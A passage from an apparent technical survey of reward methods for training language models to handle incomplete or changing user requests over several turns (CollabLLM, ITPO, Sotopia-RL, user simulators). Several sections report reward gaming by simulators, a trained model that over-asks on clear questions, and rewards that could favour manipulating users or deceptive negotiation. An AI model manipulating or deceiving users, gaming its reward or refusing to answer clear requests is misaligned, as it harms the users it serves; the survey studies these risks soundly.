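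Eight of the paper's authors then checked the labels. They objected to 26.6% of the arithmetic conversations they reviewed and 23.0% of the programming ones, but to only 0.4% of those about data records. Most objections concerned a systematic defect in the lists of required facts, which included details that only confirmed what anybody would have assumed. For instance, if a user asks for a function that sorts a list and later adds "in ascending order", the request was arguably answerable before the addition.

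The researchers repaired the labels by having a different language model remove unnecessary facts from the lists, under rules they had set beforehand. They also dropped 81 conversations, including 58 arithmetic problems in which the question came last. This left 423 conversations with 1,661 labelled turns.

The defect is more than a lapse in quality control, because whether "ascending" is missing depends on what the user takes for granted, and the request doesn't settle that. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) contrasts incomplete requests like this with ambiguous ones. An ambiguous request contains its competing readings, so a careful reader can notice them. An incomplete request can be clear about what the user wants, and nothing in its wording marks the gap. Tong and colleagues found an automatic filter for unanswerable problems 93% accurate against human labels, but they had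 created the logical gaps in those problems on purpose.

A model can also do well by counting turns, because late turns are usually answerable and early ones usually aren't. Kamiński and colleagues tried to counteract this by making about a fifth of their conversations answerable before the last turn, but how far a conversation had progressed towards its end still predicted the labels almost perfectly. RLAAR seems open to the same shortcut because in its two-piece stage, as Li and colleagues describe it, a conversation that stops early has one turn and a complete one has two.

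### Signals inside the model

A model might answer even when its internal activations indicate that information is missing. Kamiński and colleagues looked for such a signal with probes, simple classifiers that read those activations. They measured how often a probe ranks a random incomplete case above a random answerable one, where 50% is chance.

Probes trained on one set of arithmetic problems worked on another, with scores between 77% and 97% across six open models, but they failed on conversations. In three of the four models tested, the layers that had worked best on single problems scored between 20% and 55%, so the signal was absent or reversed. The probes typically indicated one or two turns too soon that the user had said enough.

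Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 93%, but most of that reflects the turn's position in the conversation. Among turns with the same number, they averaged about 80%, and a classifier given only the words the user had typed scored 79%. The information is available inside the models, but these results don't show that the models represent anything about completeness beyond surface features of the text.

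The researchers also used the conversation probe to control the models. Whenever it detected a gap, they prompted the model to ask a question, and a simulated user answered from the facts not yet revealed. The table compares the percentage of conversations that ended successfully with this method, with other rules for when to ask, and with a method that never asks but repeats all the user's messages before the final answer.

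| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Ask when the probe detects a gap | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Ask when the true label is "incomplete" | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Ask until the user has revealed everything | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |
| Repeat the user's messages at the end | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

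Using the true labels instead of the probe's predictions improved results by at most eight points, and for Qwen3.5 the results were still worse than with no intervention. One reason is that the models revised their early answers when new facts arrived, so the conversations that the probe controlled succeeded about as often with a premature answer as without one. This weakens the case for using abstention to protect the final answer, at least for these newer models in conversations of three to five turns.

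In all four models, asking until the user had revealed everything worked better than asking only while the request was incomplete. No deployed system could follow the first rule exactly, because it would need to know how much the user has left to say. But RLAAR's training labels work the same way, marking a conversation as complete only when the user has revealed every piece. The model may therefore learn to wait until the user has finished. This suits a test where the user always has another piece to give, but a real user may have nothing to add and be waiting for the answer.

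## Scoring a reply by the simulated conversation that follows (CollabLLM)

ICPO and RLAAR both need a designer who knows which requests are incomplete. A reward can avoid this by measuring what a reply leads to. If asking about party size and time usually ends in the right booking and guessing usually doesn't, asking should get a higher reward, even if nobody has labelled the request as incomplete. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *CollabLLM*. They scored each reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation from that point several times and averaging the scores of the resulting conversations.

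### From a reply to its possible continuations

The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini. Its prompt contains a hidden goal, such as a finished article the user wants, and instructs the model to keep early requests vague, save effort, and make occasional mistakes.

For a reply $a_t$ after the history $h_t$, the multiturn-aware reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}(a_t \mid h_t, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t, g)}\bigl[R^*(h_t, a_t, f \mid g)\bigr].$$

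Here $f$ is the rest of the conversation, including the user's later messages and the model's replies, and $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. Nobody can simulate every possible continuation, so Wu and colleagues sample three for each reply and stop each one after at most two further turns.

The score of a conversation $\tau$ has three parts:

$$R^*(\tau \mid g) = S(x_\tau, y_g) - \min(\lambda n_\tau, 1) + J(\tau).$$

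The task part, $S$, compares the conversation's final solution $x_\tau$ with a reference solution $y_g$, for example by running code against tests. The efficiency part is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each of the $n_\tau$ tokens in the conversation, up to a maximum of 1. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens. The last part, $J$, is a model judge's score, between 0 and 1, for how engaging and interactive the assistant is.

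CollabLLM gives each turn its own reward, built from scores for whole conversations. A question's reward is an average over three continuations, so a later mistake in one of them lowers the reward less than it would under an outcome-only reward. Other methods divide the score of a single finished conversation among its turns. The drawback of CollabLLM is the computation, because every candidate reply needs its own simulated conversations. Its short window also means that the reward doesn't count any benefit that arrives more than two turns later.

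Wu and colleagues used the reward in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o wrote several replies at each turn of a simulated conversation. They ranked these replies by reward and continued the conversation from the best one. This produced 500 conversations for each of three tasks. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these conversations, either to imitate the best replies or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. In the second stage, Llama wrote the replies itself, and training continued with DPO or with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

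### When a question earns more than an answer

Suppose a user writes "Can you book a table for Friday?" and wants it for four people at eight. The table below gives three invented continuations for each of two replies. It uses the token penalty for code and leaves out the judge's score.

| Reply | First continuation | Second continuation | Third continuation | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
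| "Done, a table for two at seven." | User corrects both details, and the model rebooks: 1 − 0.20 | User corrects only the party size: 0 − 0.20 | User doesn't notice the error: 0 − 0.05 | 0.18 |
| "For how many people, and at what time?" | User gives both details: 1 − 0.10 | User gives both details: 1 − 0.10 | User gives only the party size, and the model guesses the time wrongly: 0 − 0.15 | 0.55 |

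Asking the question scores three times as high as booking immediately. A reward based on the reply alone would barely distinguish the two, since neither has produced the right booking yet.

The scorer has access to the user's goal and the model doesn't, so a lucky guess can still score higher than a question in a particular conversation. If the user does want a table for two at seven, booking immediately would score 0.95, and asking would score 0.88 if the user answered in the same three ways. The model has to reply before the conversation reveals which kind of user it has, so the better choice depends on how common each kind is. With these figures, asking scores higher on average unless more than about 85% of users want the default booking. The reward can therefore train a model to make safe assumptions, such as writing a soup recipe for four, which would count as an error under ICPO.

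Wu and colleagues show a similar case from their coding task. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. One reply gives code at once, but the code also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. The task score was 0 for both, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the question, especially with a window of two or three turns.

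The model has to learn to ask questions from what happens after it asks them, because the calculation doesn't label the user's message as an incomplete request or the model's reply as a clarification. But the training also encourages questions more directly. The judge's rubric for interactivity gives its top mark only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and the system prompt in the paper describes an assistant that always seeks clarification when a message is unclear. The results therefore can't show how much the model would have asked if only the task score and the token penalty had counted.

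### Gains in simulation and with people

The three tasks were writing a document, solving a coding problem and solving a competition mathematics problem. The test set contained 100 articles from the website Medium, 600 coding problems and 200 mathematics problems. BLEU, the measure for documents, counts how many word sequences the result shares with the original article. The baselines were the untrained Llama model and the same model prompted to be proactive and ask clarifying questions.

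| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code (pass rate) | Mathematics (accuracy) | Interactivity on the three tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46, 22, 44 |
| With proactive prompt | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62, 34, 46 |
| Imitation of the best replies | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68, 42, 58 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78, 41, 52 |
| DPO, both stages | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92, 52, 60 |

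The paper's headline figures are an 18.5% gain in task performance and a 46.3% gain in interactivity, both for DPO. The task figure averages relative gains over the prompted model, which in absolute terms are 1.8, 2 and 4 points. The 4-point gain is on the mathematics problems and amounts to eight more correct answers. The interactivity figure is slightly too high because its mathematics part uses the unprompted model as the baseline. With the prompted model as the baseline throughout, the gain is about 44%. The interactivity gain is also less surprising than the task gain, since interactivity was part of the reward.

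Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o, whose replies the Llama model learned from in the first stage. A comparison of rewards on the document task is better evidence that looking ahead helps. On all three measures, the multiturn-aware reward did better than rewards that scored only the immediate reply, including one with the same task, efficiency and interactivity parts.

The model trained on code also asked for clarification more often when tested on questions about short stories. It did so for 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it also did not directly answer 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%. It learned to some degree to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it also became more inclined to ask in general.

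For the user study, Wu and colleagues recruited 201 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three anonymous assistants (untrained, prompted or trained). Participants rated the interaction every three turns, and at the end they rated the document and the whole interaction from 1 to 10. Compared with the untrained model, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. About 57% of its users rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39% of the untrained model's users. Users of the prompted model took the longest, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A user of the trained assistant also complained about having to repeat information.

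This is much stronger evidence than a test with the simulator used in training. However, participants had instructions to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them all at once, much like the instructions in the simulator's prompt. People who explain everything in their first message would probably have benefited less from an assistant that asks questions.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

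The reward is only as accurate as the simulated continuations. If the simulator always answers questions fully and patiently, replies that ask questions will score higher than they would with real users.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles requests from airline and shop customers. Both groups had the same 165 tasks and the same assistant. The simulators were more cooperative and gave more of their information at the start. When the assistant made an error, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. The assistant succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

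Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100 of how closely simulated users match people. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which played the user in *CollabLLM*, scored 72.1, though with a different prompt from the one used there. It was most like people in how it gave information and least like them in style. Simulators are also poor substitutes for people when rating the assistant. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the rating scale.

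*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate on τ-bench varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulators were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A model trained with these simulators could therefore serve those speakers less well without the reward showing it.

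### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

A simulator can differ from people in ways that don't matter for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, therefore judged simulators by the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GRPO and changed only the simulator. The reward was one score for the whole conversation from two model judges that were given the user's goal.

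Three of the four simulators were a model prompted to role-play a user. The simplest wrote every message itself, another began from a real user's first message, and another was given a personality such as "impatient". The fourth was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models.

The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held back from WildChat's release, and in a study with 283 participants. The participants did the writing tasks from *CollabLLM*, but at each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one and continued from it. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

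| Simulated user in training | WildBench | Human participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% | – |
| Role-play with a personality | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained on simple role-play did no better with people than the untrained one (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat both. This human result is more convincing than the WildBench result, because WildBench's conversations come from the same source as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which gives that simulator some advantage.

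The assistant trained with the role-play simulator had overfitted to it. Its judge score was 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-play simulator and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. Using a larger, more capable model for role-play didn't make the simulator significantly more useful for training, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's WildBench win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%.

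These results seem to conflict with the human study in *CollabLLM*, whose simulator also role-played from a prompt with some of the same wording. But Suh and colleagues did not test the multiturn-aware reward or train their assistants on GPT-4o replies, so *CollabLLM* may have succeeded for reasons other than its simulator. The problem also seems to depend on the task. Assistants trained with the two kinds of simulator did about equally well on WildBench's mathematics and coding questions, and the largest gap was in creative writing. The simulator's manner probably matters less when the score depends on whether the answer is correct.

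### Training with users who say less

If ordinary simulators are too informative, one remedy is to train with less informative ones. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tried this with assistants that use software tools to serve shop customers (τ²-bench) or make travel bookings (ToolWOZ). With a fixed probability, they replaced each sentence of the simulated user's replies with the marker "[inaudible]". The user's knowledge and goal stayed the same, and the simulator received no indication that sentences were missing. The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5-4B with users whose messages arrived in full and with users who lost 40% of their sentences.

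| Training | τ²-bench, full | τ²-bench, 40% lost | ToolWOZ, full | ToolWOZ, 40% lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Full messages | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% lost | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% lost | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Training with less informative users did not improve results for such users. On τ²-bench, it made results slightly worse for them and clearly worse for informative users. On ToolWOZ, training with 20% of sentences removed gave a gain of 2.5 points, which is smaller than the 6.1-point spread between three runs of one set-up. Mixing the two kinds of user, or removing more sentences as training went on, made no reliable difference either.

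Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. A prompt that warned of incomplete replies made the assistant ask five times as often after a detail was lost, but success on ToolWOZ changed by less than two points. Bao and colleagues then re-examined 150 moments in conversations where a detail seemed to have disappeared. Restoring the user's full reply raised success by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat the reply recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check, while asking after every loss recovered only 12%. The assistant evidently needed to know which missing details mattered for the task.

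The reward may be partly responsible, because GRPO gave every turn in a conversation the same credit. The researchers had more success with a method that also compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. When 40% of sentences were lost, it raised the smaller Qwen3.5-2B's success on ToolWOZ from 72.0% to 76.8%.

Lost sentences only roughly resemble the things people leave out. The marker shows exactly where something is missing, which an ordinary incomplete request doesn't. A person who never mentioned a date may also not have decided on one, and then asking them to repeat themselves is useless.

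### Measuring naturalness and coverage

A good simulator has to sound like a person and communicate its goal. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator, UserLM-2.0, with a separate reward for each.

A discriminator, a small classifier that learns to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, measures naturalness. The simulator gets the naturalness reward if the discriminator gives its side of the conversation at least a 50% chance of being real. Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the user's messages convey, as judged by a model. If the goal is a table for four at eight on the terrace, a user who mentions only the party size and the time has covered two of the three parts.

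A simulator can get a perfect coverage score without producing anything like a conversation, either by stating the entire goal in its first message or by paraphrasing the list of parts it has received. Gul and colleagues therefore give the simulator a more abstract description of the goal than the judge has, so that paraphrasing scores poorly. The naturalness reward also discourages long first messages. In their data, real users conveyed 56% of the goal in the first message, compared with 70% to 77% for two models that were only prompted to act as users.

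The simulator can also game the naturalness reward. With a fixed discriminator, it earned the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing longer messages and having fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had a related problem with a model judge that compared simulated replies with real ones. Their simulator began to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones, so they capped the reward.

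Gul and colleagues count a simulated conversation as valid if it covers at least 80% of the goal, ends properly, avoids basic errors such as copying out the goal, and passes at least one of three naturalness tests. UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 46.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for real conversations. GPT-5.6-Sol covered about 80% of the goal on average, but only 10% of its conversations passed a naturalness test and 6.7% were valid.

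Passing one test in three is a lenient standard. The strictest test uses a discriminator trained to recognise each particular simulator. On that test, UserLM-2.0 averaged 9.4 out of 100, down from 25.3 before reinforcement learning. By this measure, the training made the simulator easier to recognise, although the simulator also covered more of its goals.

It is also unclear how much validity matters for training an assistant. The fine-tuned simulator from Suh and colleagues was the best earlier one, with only 14.1% valid conversations, yet it had produced a better assistant than role-play did. Gul and colleagues evaluated their simulator but not an assistant trained with it.

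### Users who change their minds

Even a perfectly natural simulator with a fixed goal would leave out the changes of goal that people often make. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes revealing a goal from revising it. A user who asks for a restaurant in New York and then mentions being vegan has revealed more of the same goal. A user who changes New York to Brooklyn has revised it, and one who moves from finding a restaurant to booking it has switched tasks. After two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Sharded conversations and RLAAR's training data contain only the first kind, revealing, so a model can do well on them by collecting facts without discarding any.

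*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents IntentFlux, a test that measures what happens when some facts become obsolete. It starts from a task with an automatic scorer and adds two kinds of outdated information. A variant is a value the user later replaces, such as a different programming language. A decoy is a requirement the user later withdraws, and the researchers kept only decoys that would change the score if the model obeyed them. The scorer judges the result against the user's final wishes, which nobody restates at the end.

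On 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated information. The conversations also grew from 13 to 37 turns on average, but a control on 125 tasks suggests that length was a minor factor. When the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed, the score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message. The score was 0.469 in conversations with the same number of turns but real changes.

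All eight models in a further comparison had the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, fully solved 59% of the tasks from a single message but 18% after the largest number of changes. In the larger experiment, however, scores for software tool calls rose slightly as changes accumulated.

To keep track of the current request, the researchers had a separate model maintain a list of active requirements and delete any the user had withdrawn, along with conclusions that depended on them. This raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, which is far below 0.778. As with sharded conversations, the earlier turns still hurt performance even when the model had the right information.

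The multiturn-aware reward gives a model little practice at handling a change of goal, because the scorer compares every continuation with the same reference solution. The simulated user in *CollabLLM* may make a mistake and correct it, but the correction always restores the original goal. If a user did change their mind, the reward would be wrong. Suppose the user first wants a table for four, then writes "Two of us have cancelled, so make it a table for two." A scorer that still uses the first goal gives 1 to a model that ignores this message and 0 to one that follows it. Training would teach the model to ignore the change.

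Scoring against the final goal fixes this example. IntentFlux can use the final goal because its designers choose the final request first and then write the earlier versions. A developer could build training conversations the same way. This works less well when the conversation itself changes what the user wants. A user who learns that the terrace is full may settle for an indoor table, or may prefer another restaurant. If the reward accepted whatever the user wanted at the end, a model could earn it by talking users into requests that are easy to satisfy.

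## Dividing the outcome among the turns (Sotopia-RL and ITPO)

CollabLLM estimates the value of each reply by simulating several ways the conversation could continue. It takes less compute to let one conversation finish, score it, and then estimate how much each turn contributed to the score. This approach uses only the final outcome as ground truth, and nobody has to label what the user was doing with a message. Sotopia-RL uses a model judge to divide the outcome among the turns, while ITPO learns from many scored conversations how to divide it.

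### Asking a judge which turns mattered

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to handle social situations such as negotiation and persuasion. They used SOTOPIA, an environment in which two language models play characters with private goals. In one scenario, Naomi wants Sophia to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. When the conversation ends, GPT-4o rates how far a character achieved their goal on a scale from 0 to 10.

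The researchers argue that the quality of a single utterance is only loosely related to this final score. A friendly remark may build trust without advancing the goal, and a misleading claim may win a negotiation. They therefore had GPT-4o reread finished conversations, including the ending, and rate how much each utterance had contributed. If $G$ is the score for the whole conversation $\tau$ and $I(a_t,\tau)$ is the importance of the utterance $a_t$, between 0 and 1, the utterance's reward is

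$$r_t = G \cdot I(a_t,\tau).$$

In a conversation that scores 9, an utterance with an importance of 1/3 receives 3. The rewards don't have to add up to 9, because several utterances can be important. GPT-4o also rated how much each utterance improved the characters' relationship and how much it helped the character learn something new. The final reward averages the three ratings after rescaling them.

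When the policy has just written a reply, the conversation has not ended, so the reply cannot be rated in hindsight. The researchers therefore trained a separate reward model to predict these ratings from the conversation up to that point, and used its predictions as the reward in GRPO.

The table shows goal scores with GPT-4o playing the other character. The last five rows give scores for versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with Sotopia-RL or one of four other methods.

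| Model | 14 hard scenarios | All 90 scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 8.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.64 | 8.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.69 | 8.14 |
| PPDPP | 6.76 | 8.07 |
| DAT | 6.78 | 8.11 |
| DSI | 6.87 | 8.15 |
| EPO | 6.81 | 8.41 |
| Sotopia-RL | 7.17 | 8.31 |

Sotopia-RL did best on the hard scenarios, but EPO and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the full set. Another method, AMPO, reached 7.50 on the hard scenarios by reasoning at length before each utterance. Yu and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because their Sotopia-RL model replies without reasoning first.

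To find out which parts of the reward mattered, the researchers trained further versions and tested them on the hard scenarios. A model trained to imitate GPT-4o now played the other character, so these scores aren't comparable with those above.

| Reward for each utterance | Goal score |
| --- | --- |
| None (imitation of GPT-4o only) | 6.76 |
| The goal score, the same for every utterance | 5.61 |
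| The goal score, given to one decisive utterance | 6.64 |
| The goal score, in shares that add up to the total | 6.74 |
| The goal score times importance | 7.21 |
| The relationship score times importance | 7.24 |
| The knowledge score times importance | 6.93 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge combined | 7.81 |

Training with the same reward for every utterance produced a clearly worse model than imitation alone. This is weaker evidence against ordinary outcome-only training than it seems, because the reward model predicted the final score from only part of a conversation. Training then optimised the policy against that prediction one reply at a time, without running any conversation to its end.

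Training worked much better when GPT-4o rated each utterance knowing how the conversation turned out. When GPT-4o saw only the conversation before each utterance, the trained model scored 6.69 instead of 7.81.

The benefit of combining three ratings is less certain. Doubling the weight of any one of them lowered the score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding a fourth rating, for believability, lowered it to 6.30. Human annotators also saw little benefit. They rated 28 conversations per model and gave the combined version 5.89 and the goal-only version 5.80, while GPT-4o gave the two versions 7.81 and 7.21. The combined version's utterances were 77 words long, against 37 for the imitation model, which may have raised GPT-4o's scores more than the annotators'. The reward didn't include secrecy, and the model also revealed more secrets. On the full set, its score for keeping them fell from −0.09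 to −0.61, on a scale from −10 to 0.

A more basic problem with training an assistant this way is that $G$ measures the trained character's own goal. Naomi's reward depends on getting the blanket, whatever Sophia wanted. The judge is also told to rate how critical an utterance was and ignore its quality, so a lie that wins a negotiation would probably earn a high reward. Yu and colleagues list manipulation and deception among the risks of deploying such models. To train an assistant, a designer would have to replace $G$ with a score for the user's goal.

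### Learning the shares from the outcomes

ITPO, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, doesn't need a judge to explain the outcome. A second language model, $\pi_\phi$, starts as a copy of the policy and learns which replies tend to occur in successful conversations. The score of turn $k$ adds up a log-likelihood ratio for each of its tokens $y_{k,i}$:

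$$s_k = \sum_i \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,i} \mid \text{preceding text})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,i} \mid \text{preceding text})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. A turn has a positive score if the second model finds it more likely than the reference model does. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the total, $s = \sum_k s_k$, predicts the outcome $R$, which lies between 0 and 1:

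$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[R\log\sigma(s) + (1-R)\log(1-\sigma(s))\bigr], \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Suppose a conversation has three turns with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The total is 3, which corresponds to a predicted outcome of about 0.95. The basic version of ITPO uses the turn scores as rewards, alongside the outcome itself. A normalised version uses a softmax to turn them into shares of the outcome:

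$$w_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\eta)}, \qquad r_k = w_k R.$$

With the temperature $\eta$ set to 1, the shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the conversation succeeded completely, these are also the rewards. A lower temperature gives more of the reward to the best turn. At 0.4, the value used in the experiments, the first turn would get 92% of the outcome.

The loss depends only on the total, so scores of 0, 1 and 2 would predict this outcome as well as 2, 1 and 0. Only a comparison of many conversations can show which turns deserve credit, because certain kinds of reply keep appearing in the successful ones. The shares are therefore based on correlation, and a turn that tends to accompany success can get credit even if it does not cause it.

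Wang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the policy and a larger Qwen model as the simulated user. In maths tutoring, the user has a complete problem but reveals it gradually. In document writing, the user has a particular article in mind. In medical recommendation, the user is a patient who describes symptoms vaguely, and the model has up to five rounds to ask questions and give a diagnosis with advice.

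Most rows in the table use RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group. The value-model row uses PPO, in which another network learns to predict the outcome from the conversation so far. The random split gives each turn an equal share on average. All scores are out of 100.

| How the turns receive credit | Maths (accuracy) | Documents (BLEU) | Medical (score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
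| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Value model | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| Whole outcome to every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random split | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Split by a model judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Separate reward for each token | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| ITPO, turn scores | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| ITPO, normalised shares | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Normalised ITPO did best on all three tasks, scoring 3.4 to 7.5 points higher than giving every turn the whole outcome. The paper reports a 34% improvement for maths on a combined measure that deducts points for length, and more than half of that improvement came from shorter replies. With GRPO instead of RLOO, the model judge came within half a point of normalised ITPO on maths and documents. The paper gives no margins of error, so it is unclear whether ITPO was really better there.

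The judge in this comparison was also fairly weak, with 14 billion parameters. In a separate check, three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Normalised ITPO matched 48 of their 64 choices and Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, while random choices would match about 16. A strong judge might therefore divide the outcome better than ITPO, though running one on every training conversation would be slow and expensive.

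One tutoring conversation shows how a reward for clarification can emerge without anyone labelling the user's message as incomplete. From the twentieth training step on, ITPO gave its highest score to the model's first reply. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the importance of resolving ambiguity early. But the scores of individual tokens, such as "with" and "please", kept fluctuating.

However, the set-up makes this result more likely. As in *CollabLLM*, the prompts instruct the simulated user to be vague at first and the model to ask whenever a message is unclear. The paper also doesn't report how often clarifying turns earn the largest share. The example shows that ITPO can detect the value of an early question in a setting where such questions usually help.

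One weakness of normalised shares is that every turn receives 0 if the outcome is 0. An assistant that asks about party size and time but then enters the wrong date therefore gets no credit for asking.

Dividing a fixed reward among the turns can also favour short conversations. GRPO and RLOO compare a turn's reward with that of the same turn in other conversations. A correct guess that ends the conversation at once receives the whole reward of 1, whereas a question that leads to success might receive only 0.67. A guess that is right 70% of the time would then receive more reward on average than a question that always leads to the right answer. A low temperature reduces this problem if the question gets nearly all the credit. The PPO version also counts the rewards of later turns, so it is less prone to this problem.

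### The case for rewarding only the outcome

The ITPO results are also good evidence for the simplest reward, which gives every turn the whole outcome. On the medical task, this reward raised the score from 25.5 to 65.1, and dividing the outcome with ITPO added only another 4.1 points. Most of the improvement came from having a good measure of success and letting the model practise in full conversations.

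An outcome-only reward gives credit for any route to success. When a request is incomplete, the best response might be a question, a rough draft to react to, or a sensible assumption that the user can correct. The designer doesn't have to choose among these in advance. The designer also doesn't need a theory of speech acts that lists what users can do and gives rules for telling a correction from a complaint. If misreading a message leads to failure, the reward discourages the misreading even if nobody anticipated it.

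More training data reduces the noise in an outcome-only reward, leaving a signal that favours behaviour that leads to good outcomes. But more data doesn't correct a mistaken rule for judging turns, such as ICPO's, which doesn't reward sensible assumptions, because the policy learns to satisfy the rule.

This argument assumes that there are enough conversations and that some of them succeed. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) lists groups with identical outcomes as a weakness of outcome-only training. Such groups are common on hard tasks. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight conversations contains no success about 66% of the time ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$), and those groups provide no training signal. Normalised ITPO doesn't help with them, because there is no reward to divide among the turns.

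### When no answer is correct

In emotional support, even what counts as success is uncertain. Someone who describes a painful break-up may want sympathy, practical advice or just a listener, and no program can check the reply against a correct answer.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MAPO*, used a simulated user with three kinds of need: to be understood, to be comforted and to receive encouragement or help. A model judge estimates how each reply changes these needs. Their remaining strengths are coordinates $(x_t, y_t, z_t)$, and the distance from a fully supported state is

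$$d_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}.$$

The reward for a turn is the reduction in this distance, $r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$. If the distance goes from 5 to 4 and then to 4.5, the rewards are 1 and −0.5. They add up to 0.5, the improvement over the whole conversation, so the turn rewards divide the outcome exactly. Rewarding closeness to the supported state instead would give a poor reply a high score whenever earlier replies had already helped the user.

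A reply can also have delayed effects, so the method combines two comparisons. Let $R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t} r_i$ be the sum of the rewards from turn $t$ onwards, with later ones discounted by $\gamma$. The advantage is

$$A_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{R_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The first half compares $R_t$ with its values at the same turn of other conversations, which have mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The second half compares the turn's immediate reward with the rewards of all turns, which have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

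A later version of the paper renames the method MICA and tests it on 30 cases from EMPA, a benchmark of empathetic conversation. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. REINFORCE++ is another reinforcement learning algorithm. Every trained version of the model used the same turn rewards.

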